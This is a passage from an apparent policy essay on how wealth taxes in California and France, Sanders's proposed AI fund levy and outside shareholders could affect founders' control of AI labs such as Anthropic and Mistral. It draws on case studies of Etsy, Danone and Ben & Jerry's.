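The law professors Brian Galle, David Gamage and Darien Shanske and the economist Emmanuel Saez developed the measure. They answered its critics in a January 2026 memo. According to the summary in TaxProf Blog's *Galle et al.: Expert Report on Valuation of Controlling Shares*, they said critics misread the measure by claiming that the state would tax voting shares "in full regardless of their actual value". They said the state would tax shares in listed companies at the market price, whatever their voting rights.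 The three law professors repeated this in an open letter to California's billionaires, and Galle told Sosa that Tan was inventing "fake arguments".

In *Yes, the California Wealth Tax Could Tax Voting Interests*, Walczak accepted that the drafters had not intended to tax votes, but replied that their measure might still do so. The market-price rule covered a "publicly traded asset", and he pointed out that a founder's high-vote shares are not publicly traded, even when the company is. They turn into ordinary shares when the founder sells, so nobody can buy them on an exchange. If they were not publicly traded assets, they fell into the category with the voting clause.

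The valuation firm Stout thought the drafters' reading was "far from clear" from the wording, but that the case for it was strong at many companies. Founders' high-vote shares usually earn the same dividends as the listed shares, and their owners can exchange them for listed shares at any time. Apart from the votes, a valuer would therefore have little reason to price the two classes differently.

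The definition of a publicly traded asset gives some support to both sides. It covered assets traded on an exchange, on an active secondary market, or on an online platform that regularly matches buyers and sellers. High-vote shares fit none of these. But it also covered any other asset whose value the Franchise Tax Board, California's income tax agency, found "readily ascertainable through similar means". A share that its owner can swap for a listed one fits that description well. The wording therefore supports the drafters if the board made that finding for high-vote shares, and Walczak if it did not.

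The board would probably have used it, since hardly anyone defended the alternative. Ro Khanna, who campaigned for the tax, didn't want it to fall on voting shares. The measure also let the board issue rules until 2028 without the usual procedure, so the board could have settled the matter within months. Before the vote, though, a spokesman told Sosa that the board does not comment on proposed measures, so founders didn't know what it would do.

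Galle reassured founders that a judge would rely on the drafters' public statements, so "that last word will be our word". That was too confident. California judges try to establish what voters intended when they passed a measure, and usually start with its wording and the official voter guide. They would give less weight to Galle's letter to billionaires.

Founders could also challenge the presumption and use a professional appraisal instead, if they showed by "clear and convincing evidence" that it substantially overstated what they owned. Walczak thought Xu would almost certainly win such a challenge, but that others might not. In his example, an appraiser values a business at $5 billion and the tax board values it at $6 billion. The taxpayer could then owe a $10 million penalty, and the appraiser another $1 million. Stout reported early signs that some national valuation firms would refuse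 the work.

### Where private labs stood

The drafters' main defence did not cover private AI labs, because their assurances were about listed companies. Stout read the voting clause as applying directly to private companies. In Stout's example, someone with 55% of the votes and 10% of the value counts as owning 55%, even though they would get only 10% of the dividends or sale price.

The simple ratio fits private labs better than listed companies, because a private lab's latest funding round would usually have set its minimum value. A lab that loses money has no profits for the default formula to multiply, but it would still be valued at $10 billion or more if it had raised money at that valuation.

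The clause would have been hardest on founders who had sold most of their company to investors but kept extra votes. Two founders who own 60% of a lab in ten-vote shares have about 94% of the votes and would have paid a little under 8% of their holding. A founder who owns only 10% of the lab in such shares, a more likely stake after several large funding rounds, has about 53% of the votes and would have paid 26%.

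Taxing voting power might even have turned people with far less than $1 billion into billionaires for tax purposes. Suppose a founder owns 5% of a lab worth $5 billion, a stake of $250 million. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, the founder has about 34% of the votes and counts as owning $1.7 billion of the lab. The tax would be about $86 million, more than a third of the founder's real stake. Sosa wrote that the drafters had promised in a February report that entrepreneurs who weren't yet billionaires would pay nothing. To owe nothing, this founder would have had to pay for an appraisal and argue successfully for a lower valuation.

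Some private labs might have avoided the clause through the definition of a publicly traded asset. If a lab's shares traded regularly on an online platform, its founders could have argued that their shares should be valued at the platform's price. The argument would be weaker for high-vote shares, which rarely trade there.

### An illustration with Anthropic's numbers

Anthropic went public about two weeks after the November 3 vote. If the measure had passed, the state would have valued the founders' shares on December 31, with the new voting structure already in place.

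In a hypothetical company worth $1.5 trillion, a founder group with 50.1% of the votes and a tenth of the value would hold shares worth $150 billion. A 5% tax on the market value of those shares would be $7.5 billion. If the state treated their votes as ownership, it would tax them on about $750 billion, and they would owe nearly $38 billion, or 25% of what their shares are worth. To pay that after capital gains tax at 37%, they would have to sell about 40% of their shares.

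Anthropic's founders would have kept control even then, because their holdings would have stayed far above the minimum needed for a say over the Class F share. They would have lost a great deal of money and a few percentage points of the vote.

The Class F share is also hard to fit into the drafters' reading. Stout's reason for valuing high-vote shares like listed ones was that both earn the same money, but the Class F share earns nothing. The wording of the voting clause fits the Class F share better than it fits Zuckerberg's shares. The founders would have had to argue that a share with no claim on profits plainly isn't worth half the company, and they would probably have won.

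### Whether votes should be taxed

The Bloomberg columnist Justin Fox (2026), in *Proposed Billionaire Tax Exposes Dual-Share Racket*, agreed that the clause could raise the rate far above 5% for Brin and several other prominent billionaires. But he blamed this on shares that let founders control far more of a company than they own.

This argument has some merit, since a founder who fights for extra votes when the company goes public can hardly claim on a tax return that they are worthless. But the clause valued those votes implausibly highly. If control made a founder's shares worth 20% more than ordinary ones, a 5% tax on their full value would come to 6% of the market price. The tax would reach 25% only if the votes made the shares worth five times as much as ordinary ones.

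People who want to weaken founder control might have welcomed the high tax on voting power. The founder with 10% of a company and ten votes per share could have cut the rate from 26% to 5% by exchanging those shares for ordinary ones before the valuation date. The clause would in effect have charged founders for keeping control, which a tax on market value does not. If opponents of the tax were right that safety depends on founders, this clause was the most dangerous part of the measure for AI. The measure's drafters insisted that they had never meant the clause to apply to listed companies.

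### How Meta prepared

Meta's directors took the threat seriously enough to change the company's shares. Gioino (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* that a committee of independent directors concluded that Zuckerberg was "not on the verge of losing voting control". But the committee named the tax as one of the main things that could change this, because he would have to sell shares or borrow against them to pay it.

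In August the committee offered to issue non-voting shares, but only if Proposition 40 passed and Zuckerberg's tax came due. He wanted something that would also work if other places proposed similar taxes. In September he told the committee that he would soon have to start moving out of California. Under the final deal, every shareholder gets one non-voting share for each share they own, and Zuckerberg can immediately sell a fifth of his new shares, or a tenth of his whole stake, for any reason. In return he agreed to stay in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years. The directors had said it was crucial to keep him close to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division.

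The size of the deal suggests that Meta expected the drafters' reading to prevail. Gioino estimated the possible tax at $12 billion, roughly 5% of Zuckerberg's stake. Selling a tenth of his shares would cover that and the capital gains tax on the sale, but it would fall far short of the $48 billion that Walczak estimated from Zuckerberg's votes.

The prospect of a wealth tax allowed Meta to obtain the non-voting shares it had given up on in 2017. Zuckerberg can sell some of them for any reason, so he can now turn shares into cash without losing votes, even though the tax failed. This precedent is uncomfortable for defenders of wealth taxation who hoped it would reduce founders' control, because founders at other companies could ask for the same.

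### The campaign and the result

About 52% of voters rejected Proposition 40. The opposing committee raised more than $333 million, nearly a third of it from Brin, and the "no" side raised roughly ten times as much as the "yes" side, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026), an Associated Press report.

Tech billionaires had also put two rival measures, Propositions 41 and 42, on the ballot to cancel the tax if it passed. Proposition 42 passed narrowly, and legislators can't override it. It bans new taxes on personal property such as business holdings, intellectual property and financial assets. Supporters advertised it as protection for pensions and retirement accounts. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reported that billionaires spent $159 million on it. That sum may overlap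 with the $333 million, because the same committee backed both campaigns.

There is no good evidence that founder control moved many voters. In the Associated Press's poll, most voters under 30 supported the tax, while about seven in ten of those aged 65 and over opposed it. Support was about half among households earning less than $100,000 and closer to four in ten among those earning more. These figures don't show why people voted as they did. The main public arguments against the tax were that billionaires would leave and that the state would lose jobs and their income tax as a result. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed it, calling it a bad financial deal for the state.

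A very small effect could still have mattered, since the result would have been a tie if one voter in fifty had switched from no to yes. Founder control may also have influenced the vote indirectly, through the donors. Several billionaires had told Pirate Wires that they feared losing their companies, but they also had ordinary financial reasons to give. At the market price, 5% of Brin's Alphabet stake was nearly $12 billion, more than a hundred times the $100 million or so he gave. He would have owed that tax only if California still counted him as a resident.

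Californians still supported some taxes on the rich. In the same election, they indefinitely extended a tax increase on incomes above $371,000, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Washington's voters upheld a tax on household income over $1 million. Neither measure makes a founder sell shares, but we can't tell from the results whether that explains the different outcomes or whether other factors do, such as how much the opponents spent.

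The union offered in June to cut the rate to 2%, but talks with Newsom's office failed. The union now plans to try again in 2028. A new wealth tax would also need voters to lift the ban they just approved in Proposition 42. The new tax's drafters could settle the argument about voting power by stating that a founder's shares in a listed or private company are taxed on their claim to the company's value.

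## Who would end up with the shares

The objection assumes that founders would have to sell to people who care less about safety, such as competitors, foreign owners or funds that want only returns. People in France have argued most about who would buy the shares, because a wealth tax proposed there would fall on the founders of the country's best-known AI lab.

### Mistral and the Zucman tax

Gabriel Zucman wants everyone with more than €100 million to pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year. People whose other taxes already come to that much would owe nothing more, as he explained in The Connexion's *Gabriel Zucman on France’s ‘Zucman tax’*. He expects the tax to cover about 1,800 households and opposes any exemption for shares people hold in their own companies.

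Mistral became the standard example against the tax in September 2025, when a funding round valued the company at €11.7 billion. Its three founders, Arthur Mensch, Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample, each owned at least 8%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mistral's Three Founders Become First AI Billionaires in France* (2025). A stake of 8% was worth about €940 million, so each founder would have owed about €19 million a year, or €56 million together. *La taxe Zucman* (2026), a critical study from the French business think tank Institut de l'Entreprise, put the joint bill at €47 million because it assumed the founders owned about 20% between them. Mistral had annualised revenue of around €300 million at the time, made no profit and paid no dividends.

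Mensch, the chief executive, said on French television that funding rounds raise a company's valuation without necessarily giving its owners any cash. His remark was about finding the money to pay a wealth tax, not about control or safety.

If the founders sold shares to pay the tax, each would sell about 2% of their holding a year. Unlike a Californian founder, they probably wouldn't have to sell more to cover capital gains tax, because the tax on the sale should count towards the 2% minimum. An 8% stake would shrink to 7.84% after one year and about 6.5% after ten.

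Mistral's next funding round diluted the founders much faster than the tax would. In September 2026 the company raised €3 billion at a valuation of just over €21 billion. Orrick (2026), the law firm that advised Mistral, described this as a post-money valuation, which includes the new money, so the new shares are about 3/21 of the company, or 14%. A founder who had 8% and bought none of the new shares dropped to about 6.9% at once, a reduction that would take seven and a half years under the tax.

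The 2025 round had a similar effect. Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a post-money valuation of €11.7 billion, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025), so the money bought 14.5% of the company. Someone who owned shares before both rounds and bought no more saw their percentage stake shrink by 27% in about a year.

#### Would the buyers be foreign?

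Philippe Aghion debated the tax with Zucman at a start-up conference in Paris that September. According to French Tech Journal's *Wealth Tax Smackdown*, he warned that France would "miss the AI revolution" if it forced founders to sell to foreign buyers. He suggested alternatives, including a 0.5% rate with exemptions for young companies. Zucman replied that cases like Mistral were a few dozen exceptions and that the government could find solutions for them.

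Aghion's fear is reasonable, but Mistral already chooses to sell far more shares to foreigners than the tax would force its founders to sell. Its American shareholders in 2025 included Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Lightspeed and Nvidia. Samsung led the 2026 round, and funds managed by BlackRock joined it, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026). At the new valuation, the three founders together would owe about €86 million a year, roughly 3% of what that round raised. Opponents can fairly reply that Mistral can spend the €3 billion from the round on chips and research, but would receive none of the money from its founders' share sales.

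The Institut de l'Entreprise argued that American or Chinese funds would probably buy the shares, because Europe has too few investors willing to put several million euros a year into minority stakes in unlisted companies. That may be true of an obscure start-up, but it is hard to believe of Mistral, whose latest round attracted BNP Paribas, the Dutch company ASML and Bpifrance, the French state investment bank. One of the round's leaders was the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up with about €5 billion so that large technology companies wouldn't have to raise money abroad, according to The Next Web's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*. The fund could buy all the shares the founders sold in a year with less than 2% of its money.

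#### Paying the tax in shares

In September 2025 Zucman proposed that founders without cash pay the tax in kind, by giving shares to a public fund run by Bpifrance. In Mistral's case, the state could then resell the shares to the company's employees or to French investors, according to BSI Economics' *The Zucman Tax*. That would answer Aghion's worry, since the state would choose the buyers.

Paying in shares also helps when nobody knows what a company is worth. A founder who owes 2% of a holding can hand over 2% of those shares, so the company's value is needed only to determine whether the founder is above the threshold.

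Among its three criticisms, the Institut de l'Entreprise said that the government would get no money to spend until the company paid dividends or someone bought the shares, and that the state would slowly nationalise French companies. The study put the state's stake at about 18% of the capital after ten years and more than 33% after twenty. Nicolas Dufourcq, who runs Bpifrance, had given a similar warning about LVMH, Kering and Free, three groups that French billionaires control.

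The study's percentages are correct only if the people paying the tax in shares own the whole company. After ten years, the state would have 18% of the founders' holdings, not 18% of Mistral. If the founders started with 24% between them, the state would own 4.4% of the company after ten years and 8% after twenty, less than ASML owned in 2025. The owners of LVMH could pay from dividends instead, so they would have little reason to hand over shares.

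Three entrepreneurs who support the tax suggested letting founders keep the votes on the shares they hand over and giving them an option to buy the shares back. The Institut de l'Entreprise objected that such a stake would be empty, because Bpifrance wouldn't vote, might get no dividends and couldn't be sure of keeping the shares. This objection is good if the aim is public control but weaker if the aim is revenue. A non-voting share still gains value when the company grows, and under a fairly priced option, founders would pay the state for that growth when they bought the shares back.

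The third criticism was that founders who disliked having the state as a shareholder would sell to foreign funds instead. The study added that a growing state stake would deter other investors. Investors evidently tolerate public shareholders, since Bpifrance owned Mistral shares before the 2026 round and Luxembourg's government bought shares in that round. They might be less willing to accept one whose stake grew every year by law.

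Xavier Timbeau, an economist at the French research institute OFCE, argued in *Why and How Should the Richest Be Taxed?* (2026) that a tax based on market valuations gives founders a reason to avoid funding rounds and stock market listings, which reveal what their companies are worth. Letting founders pay in shares doesn't remove that reason, though an AI lab could hardly avoid raising money from investors for long, because it needs billions for computing power. Timbeau would instead tax gains when people sell assets, give them away or leave them to heirs, so no founder would owe tax merely for keeping shares.

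Zucman rejects exemptions because of France's experience with its old wealth tax. That tax exempted many business assets, and he told The Connexion that billionaires paid an effective rate of 0.005% shortly before France abolished it. An exemption for "innovative" companies would protect Mistral's founders, but it would also encourage other rich people to arrange their wealth so that it appeared to qualify.

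#### Before the 2027 election

The National Assembly passed a bill containing the tax in February 2025, but the Senate rejected it in June. The Assembly declined to add the tax to the budget that autumn and rejected it again in October 2026 after a bad-tempered debate. Boursorama's *Budget : la taxe Zucman enflamme les débats à l'Assemblée* (2026) described the debate as already aimed at the presidential election. In November, Zucman proposed another levy to recover what he considers billionaires' unpaid taxes, in a manifesto that about a hundred public figures supported (Boursorama, *Gabriel Zucman prône un impôt pour régulariser les "impayés" des milliardaires*, 2026).

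The Socialists and the left-wing party La France insoumise have made the wealth tax a central demand. Zucman has said that France will eventually adopt it, according to Il Foglio's *Mistral AI is growing in France* (2026). Aghion now proposes inheritance tax relief for people who give part of their estates to foundations that fund innovation and research. Whether the wealth tax passes depends mostly on who wins the 2027 presidential election and whether the new president has a majority in parliament.

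The tax is small beside Mistral's funding rounds only if the rate stays near 2%, and the rate could change. The Institut de l'Entreprise reported that in May 2026 Zucman discussed rates of 6% or 8% to stop billionaires' fortunes from growing. At 8%, Mistral's founders would lose as much of their stake in two years as they lost in the 2026 funding round, and would have to find European buyers for about €350 million of shares a year.

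### Does taxing residents favour foreign owners?

Business owners in Norway and France make a more general argument about foreign buyers. A wealth tax usually falls on a country's residents, so a Norwegian pays it on shares in a Norwegian company, but an American with the same shares doesn't. The shares therefore seem to be worth more to the American, and should gradually end up abroad even if no owner is short of cash.

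Petter Bjerksund and Guttorm Schjelderup, economists at the Norwegian School of Economics, showed that this reasoning leaves out what the Norwegian would do with the money from a sale. Suppose a share pays €8 a year for ever, and investments with the same risk return 8%. An untaxed foreigner would pay €100 for it. A resident who owes a 2% wealth tax would pay €2 a year on the share and keep €6. If the resident still expected to earn 8% elsewhere, the share would be worth only €75 to them, and they would sell it for €100.

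But the resident would owe the wealth tax on the next investment too. Putting the €100 into something else would bring in €8 before tax and €6 after it, exactly as much as keeping the share. If D is the yearly payment, r the return on other investments and t the tax rate, the share's value V to the resident satisfies

V = (D − tV) / (r − t),

which simplifies to V = D / r. The tax rate drops out, so the resident and the foreigner value the share equally.

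The result depends on the law treating all of a resident's assets alike. If France taxed a lab's shares on their full price but other investments on 80% of theirs, those other investments would earn 6.4% after tax. The lab's share would then be worth about €95 to the resident, who would gain by selling it to a foreigner for €100. Norway, by contrast, counts listed shares at 80% of their value and some other assets in full, which gives residents a reason to outbid foreigners for the shares.

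Even with equal valuations, a founder who has no cash still has to sell something to pay the tax, but the tax doesn't make a foreign buyer more likely. Most French savers, and the funds and banks that invest for them, wouldn't owe the tax, because it starts at €100 million. The tax would slowly reduce how much the richest residents can invest, which matters most in a country where a few families provide much of the capital for new companies.

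Founders could also become foreign owners by moving abroad. Norway raised its wealth tax in 2022, and the Institut de l'Entreprise counted 261 departures of wealthy residents that year, about twice the earlier rate. The French bill would have kept taxing people for five years after they left, and Zucman has suggested ten. If Mensch moved to London with all his shares, Mistral would have a foreign owner, but the move would matter little for AI safety because the same person would be making the decisions.

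A hostile government would be a more worrying owner than a founder who had moved abroad. But it would struggle to gain control by buying the shares founders sold to pay a 2% tax, because Mistral's three founders together would sell less than half a per cent of the company each year. France and the United States can also block foreign purchases that threaten national security, with or without a wealth tax.

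### Rivals and suppliers

Amazon and Google are the obvious test of the fear that shares would go to competitors, since both sell their own AI models and own large parts of Anthropic. They bought those stakes without a wealth tax, and neither stake carries general votes. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) valued the stakes at about $161 billion and $147 billion, respectively, at the offer price.

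Contracts also limit how much each investor can own. Data Center Dynamics reported that, according to court filings from 2025, Google could own at most 15% of Anthropic and had no votes, board seats or right to send an observer to board meetings. Google also agreed to buy $10 billion of shares alongside the flotation, but if the purchase took it over an ownership threshold, it would get fewer shares and lend Anthropic the rest of the money (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026)).

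Amazon's limit is less firm because Amazon can waive it. Amazon owns notes that it can convert into shares only while its stake is no more than 12%. Lichtenberg reported that Amazon chose not to waive this cap for the flotation. If it did waive the cap and converted all its notes, it would own 23.6% of Anthropic, though still without general votes.

These arrangements don't settle what would happen to shares the founders sold to pay a tax. The founders own voting Class A shares, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says Class A stock is not convertible. A competitor could therefore buy the shares on Nasdaq and get their votes, unless it had agreed not to buy any.

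A buyer of the founders' Class A shares would gain little influence, because all of those shares together carry only about 7% of the general vote. To pay a 2% tax and the capital gains tax on the sales, the seven founders would sell about 50 million shares a year, roughly 0.3% of the company. On an open exchange, most would probably go to index funds, pension funds and individuals. American law also requires companies to notify the antitrust authorities before buying a large block of voting shares, which makes it hard for a rival to buy one secretly.

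Amazon and Google have much more influence through their contracts. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that these companies might put their own needs first when computing power is scarce, and might learn things about it that help them compete with it.

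Money from suppliers can also push a lab towards profit. Rijo found that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. If delaying a model would put that money at risk, Anthropic's founders would have a reason to release it early even if they owned every voting share, and this would be true with or without a wealth tax.

A young private lab with ordinary shares is more exposed, because a supplier that bought its founders' shares would get votes. The supplier might also be the only bidder able and willing to buy. But such a lab can usually refuse to approve a transfer. If it did, the supplier would not get the shares, though the founders would still have difficulty raising the cash for the tax. Suppliers also find it easier to invest through funding rounds, as Samsung and ASML did at Mistral.

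### The state as owner

When founders pay in shares, the government decides who ends up with them. It can keep the shares, with or without voting them, or sell them. A government can also avoid taking shares.

In *Solving the Valuation Challenge* (2023), Galle, Gamage and Shanske, who later helped to draft Proposition 40, proposed the ULTRA method. A founder whose shares are hard to sell could give the government a notional claim on them instead of cash. The government would get a fraction of whatever the shares eventually bring in. The claim would carry no votes, and the founder would remain the legal owner of every share.

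Suppose a founder owns $1 billion of an unlisted lab and owes 2% a year, ignoring any threshold. Each year the government gains a claim to 2% of the part of the holding still free of any claim. After ten years it has a claim to 18.3% of the holding, and nobody has had to value the lab in the meantime. If the founder then sells the whole holding for $3 billion, the government gets about $549 million. If the lab has failed, the government gets nothing, and the founder never had to borrow or sell to pay tax on wealth that disappeared.

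The table below shows what each method would do to Mistral after ten years of a 2% tax. It assumes that the founders start with 24%, every share has one vote, and the company issues no new shares.

| How the founders pay | State's economic stake | State's votes | Founders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell shares to private buyers | None | None | 19.6% |
| Give shares to the state | 4.4% | 4.4% | 19.6% |
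| Give shares but keep the votes | 4.4% | None | 24% |
| ULTRA claim | 4.4% | None | 24% |

The ULTRA method almost completely avoids the objection about control, because no buyer is involved and founders keep their votes. It would disappoint people who support the tax in order to weaken founders. After twenty years, a founder would have all the original votes but only 67% of the original economic interest, so the gap between voting power and ownership that Bebchuk and Kastiel criticized would grow.

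The government also takes a risk by having no votes, because a founder who controls a lab could reduce the value of existing shares by taking a large salary or awarding themselves new shares. A founder who never sold would never pay, unless the law treated death and gifts as sales. Future legislators might cancel the claims before the money arrived, particularly if the people who owed it were generous donors.

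### Sanders's levy on AI companies

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would give the public far more of the AI industry than any of these methods. It would tax companies rather than people, so it is not a wealth tax as this debate normally uses the term. The largest AI companies would pay a one-off tax of 50% of their equity, in shares, to a public fund that Sanders expects to be worth $7 trillion. According to Avi-Yonah's *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, smaller AI companies would owe the tax once their annual AI sales reached $200 million. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them, so that the public owned half of just the AI business.

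The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz developed the idea behind the bill. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe a tax paid in newly issued shares. For the fund to own half of a company, the company would have to issue it as many new shares as already exist. No founder would need to find cash or sell anything, but every owner's percentage would halve, including those of pension funds and foreign governments. A 2% annual tax would take about 34 years to halve a founder's stake.

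The effect on control would depend on which shares the fund received. In the professors' original proposal, a company gives the fund shares in exact proportion to the classes it already has. At Meta, the fund would get half of the ten-vote shares and half of the ordinary ones, and Zuckerberg's 61% of the votes would drop to about 30%. The rule is harder to apply to Anthropic, because only one Class F share exists. If the fund received only Class A and Class N shares, it would own half of the company and cast about a quarter of the general vote, and the founders would still have 50.1%.

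The bill also guarantees the fund seats on the companies' boards, which would give it power beyond its votes. An independent commission of seven members from both parties would run the fund. The president would nominate them from a list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and the fund's own solvency.

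Bearer-Friend and Polcz defended the bill, arguing that it would raise money, spread wealth and give the public a say in AI companies' most important decisions. They also thought the public was owed a share because the companies trained their models on its writing and data. They contrasted the bill with a voluntary scheme that President Trump and Sam Altman were discussing. They expected that scheme to produce non-voting stakes or shares of revenue, negotiated in private. In their view, companies would be giving these up in exchange for lighter regulation.

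#### Can the fund pay out and keep its votes?

The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year for direct payments to Americans and services such as health care and housing. Avi-Yonah, a tax professor at the University of Michigan, pointed out that AI companies rarely pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to raise money and might end up with none. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz expected the stake to be large enough for the fund to sell shares regularly without losing influence.

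The arithmetic supports Avi-Yonah's argument. If a fund covered the whole payout by selling 5% of its remaining shares each year, its stake in a company would fall from 50% to 30% after ten years and 18% after twenty. The buyers would be the same investors who might buy shares from a founder with a tax bill. The fund could keep its stake only if the companies began to pay large dividends, which would give the fund's directors a reason to press for profits.

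Avi-Yonah wanted the government to have a "golden share", which gives its owner a veto over certain decisions however little of the company they otherwise own. Britain kept such shares in some of the industries it privatized. A golden share would separate the public's control of a company from its income from that company, much as the Class F share does for Anthropic's founders. It could do this without a levy of 50%, or any levy.

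#### Owner and regulator

A government that owns half of an AI company also writes the rules the company has to follow. When the Trump administration took a stake in the chipmaker Intel, Mike Schmidt and Todd Fisher, who ran the Biden administration's semiconductor programme, asked whether officials would act "as national stewards or as corporate shareholders", a question Avi-Yonah quoted.

The figures in the Sanders bill illustrate the conflict. A 5% payout from a $7 trillion fund is $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 for each American if the government distributed it equally. If a regulator delayed every company's next model for safety testing and their shares fell by a tenth, the fund would lose $700 billion and the payout would fall by about $100 a person. Voters would notice the smaller payment immediately, but might never learn of an accident that the testing had prevented. Today's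 shareholders have the same interest in avoiding delays, but there are fewer of them and they don't appoint the regulator.

Avi-Yonah also expected that if AI seriously harmed the public, voters might blame the government for having owned the company and failed to stop it. He thought this could discourage politicians from taking the shares. It could also make them more careful owners if they did, because a politician who can lose office over an accident has a stronger reason to prevent one than a fund manager whose other investments would be unaffected.

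Public ownership would give officials some useful powers through a company's directors, who can ask to see safety tests that the company would never publish and can object before a release instead of investigating afterwards. A disclosure law could give regulators much of this power without giving them an interest in the share price.

A state with votes in the labs may be the most troubling owner for people who fear concentrated power, because it already commands an army. Bearer-Friend and Polcz compared the proposed commission with the Federal Reserve, which has long resisted political pressure. But a president who wanted to direct the labs would need to win over only four of the commission's seven members. Directing the founders' votes at Anthropic also takes four people.

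## What outside shareholders do to companies with a mission

Opponents of a wealth tax expect the funds and savers who would buy a founder's shares to push the lab towards profit. Because no mission-driven lab has yet spent years under ordinary shareholders, much of the evidence comes from other industries, where companies with a public goal have clashed with their investors.

### Etsy and Danone

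Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade goods, went public in 2015 with one vote per share and no controlling shareholder. The non-profit B Lab had certified it as a B Corp, a company that meets certain social and environmental standards. In May 2017 the hedge fund Black-and-White Capital, which owned 2% of the shares, published two letters complaining about slowing sales growth, according to Retail Dive. Reuters' *E-commerce Site Etsy Names New CEO as Shares Plummet 14%* (2017) reported that the fund wanted Etsy to explore a sale and separate the roles of chairman and chief executive.

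Etsy announced the same day that Chad Dickerson, who did both jobs, would leave, and it reported a small quarterly loss. Within two weeks the investment firms TPG and Dragoneer had bought shares, and the new chief executive, Josh Silverman, was reviewing the company's plans to find the "most value-enhancing" opportunities. Etsy cut more than a fifth of its staff that year.

In November Silverman gave up Etsy's B Corp certification. To keep it, Etsy would have had to become a benefit corporation, a process he called complicated and untested for a public company, according to EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Gives Up B Corp Status to Maintain Corporate Structure*. At the time, Delaware law required the holders of two-thirds of the shares to approve such a change.

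Etsy fits the objection well, because an investor with 2% of the votes asked for changes and the company became more commercial within months. But nobody bought the company, and in 2019 it began paying to offset all the carbon emissions from its deliveries. Its new shareholders seem to have tolerated a mission that was cheap and popular with customers. Shareholders might be less tolerant of an AI lab delaying a powerful model for safety testing, since the delay might be expensive and unpopular with customers.

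Danone, the French food group, had no controlling shareholder either. In June 2020 about 99% of its shareholders voted to make it an *entreprise à mission*, a French legal status for companies that write social and environmental goals into their articles. Artisan Partners, an American fund manager, did not support the change, according to a New York Times report quoted by Econlib. Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive, told shareholders they had "toppled the statue" of Milton Friedman, the economist who argued that a company's duty is to make money for its owners (FoodNavigator, *Danone jettisons Faber as Chairman and CEO*, 2021).

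Danone's board removed Faber nine months later. Artisan and another fund, Bluebell Capital Partners, had asked it to replace him, though together they owned less than 6% of the company, according to The Conversation. They blamed him for poor results and questionable investments. *Danone board ousts boss Faber after activist pressure* noted that the pandemic had also hurt sales to restaurants. Faber offered to step down as chief executive and stay on as chairman, but less than two weeks later the board removed him from both jobs. Afanasieva pointed out in *Danone CEO exit gives France governance upgrade* that the funds didn't need a shareholder vote.

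The Danone case is weaker evidence of mission drift than headlines at the time suggested. According to IMD, Bluebell objected to how Faber balanced sustainability against shareholders' returns, not to the sustainability agenda itself. Danone also kept its legal status as a company with a mission after he left. The funds may have cared more about getting a better manager than about changing the mission.

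Whoever runs a company decides what its mission requires. If a lab's charter commits it only to benefiting humanity, new owners could leave the charter unchanged and appoint someone to run the lab who thinks faster releases benefit humanity.

### Ben & Jerry's

Founders with extra votes may still give up control. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield controlled their ice-cream company through multi-class shares after it went public in 1984, according to Fried and Reiter. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the company.

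To buy Ben & Jerry's, Unilever agreed to share power with an independent board. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations, while the board was responsible for the social mission and the "essential integrity" of the brand. Nine of the board's 11 members chose their own successors, and Unilever had no right to dismiss them, even though it owned every share. The arrangement is probably the closest precedent for Anthropic's trust.

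Ben & Jerry's arrangement with Unilever lasted about twenty years without an open fight. In 2008, by the board's account, Unilever dropped a plan to close a factory in Vermont because the board objected. Then in July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in what it called the Occupied Palestinian Territory and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Israeli law forbids companies to refuse sales based on location, so Fried and Reiter argue that Ben & Jerry's could stop selling in the territories only by leaving Israel altogether.

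Unilever's shareholders objected to the Ben & Jerry's boycott, partly for reasons other than profit. At least six American states with laws against boycotts of Israel ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor who was buying Unilever shares, advised its chief executive to end the boycott and later joined Unilever's board. In June 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely.

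Ben & Jerry's independent directors sued Unilever twice. In 2025 Unilever stopped paying about $5 million a year to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, saying its trustees had resisted an audit. It then spun off its ice-cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum set a nine-year term limit that counted years already served, which removed the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only two company appointees on the board. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the new rules.

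Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the directors harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried has worked as an expert witness in a related arbitration. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but it had also released disappointing results, so the harm to investors is hard to measure. It is clearer that the directors' written powers gave them little protection once an owner was determined to remove them. The owner controlled the money and the staff, and the directors could only sue.

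### Companies that foundations control

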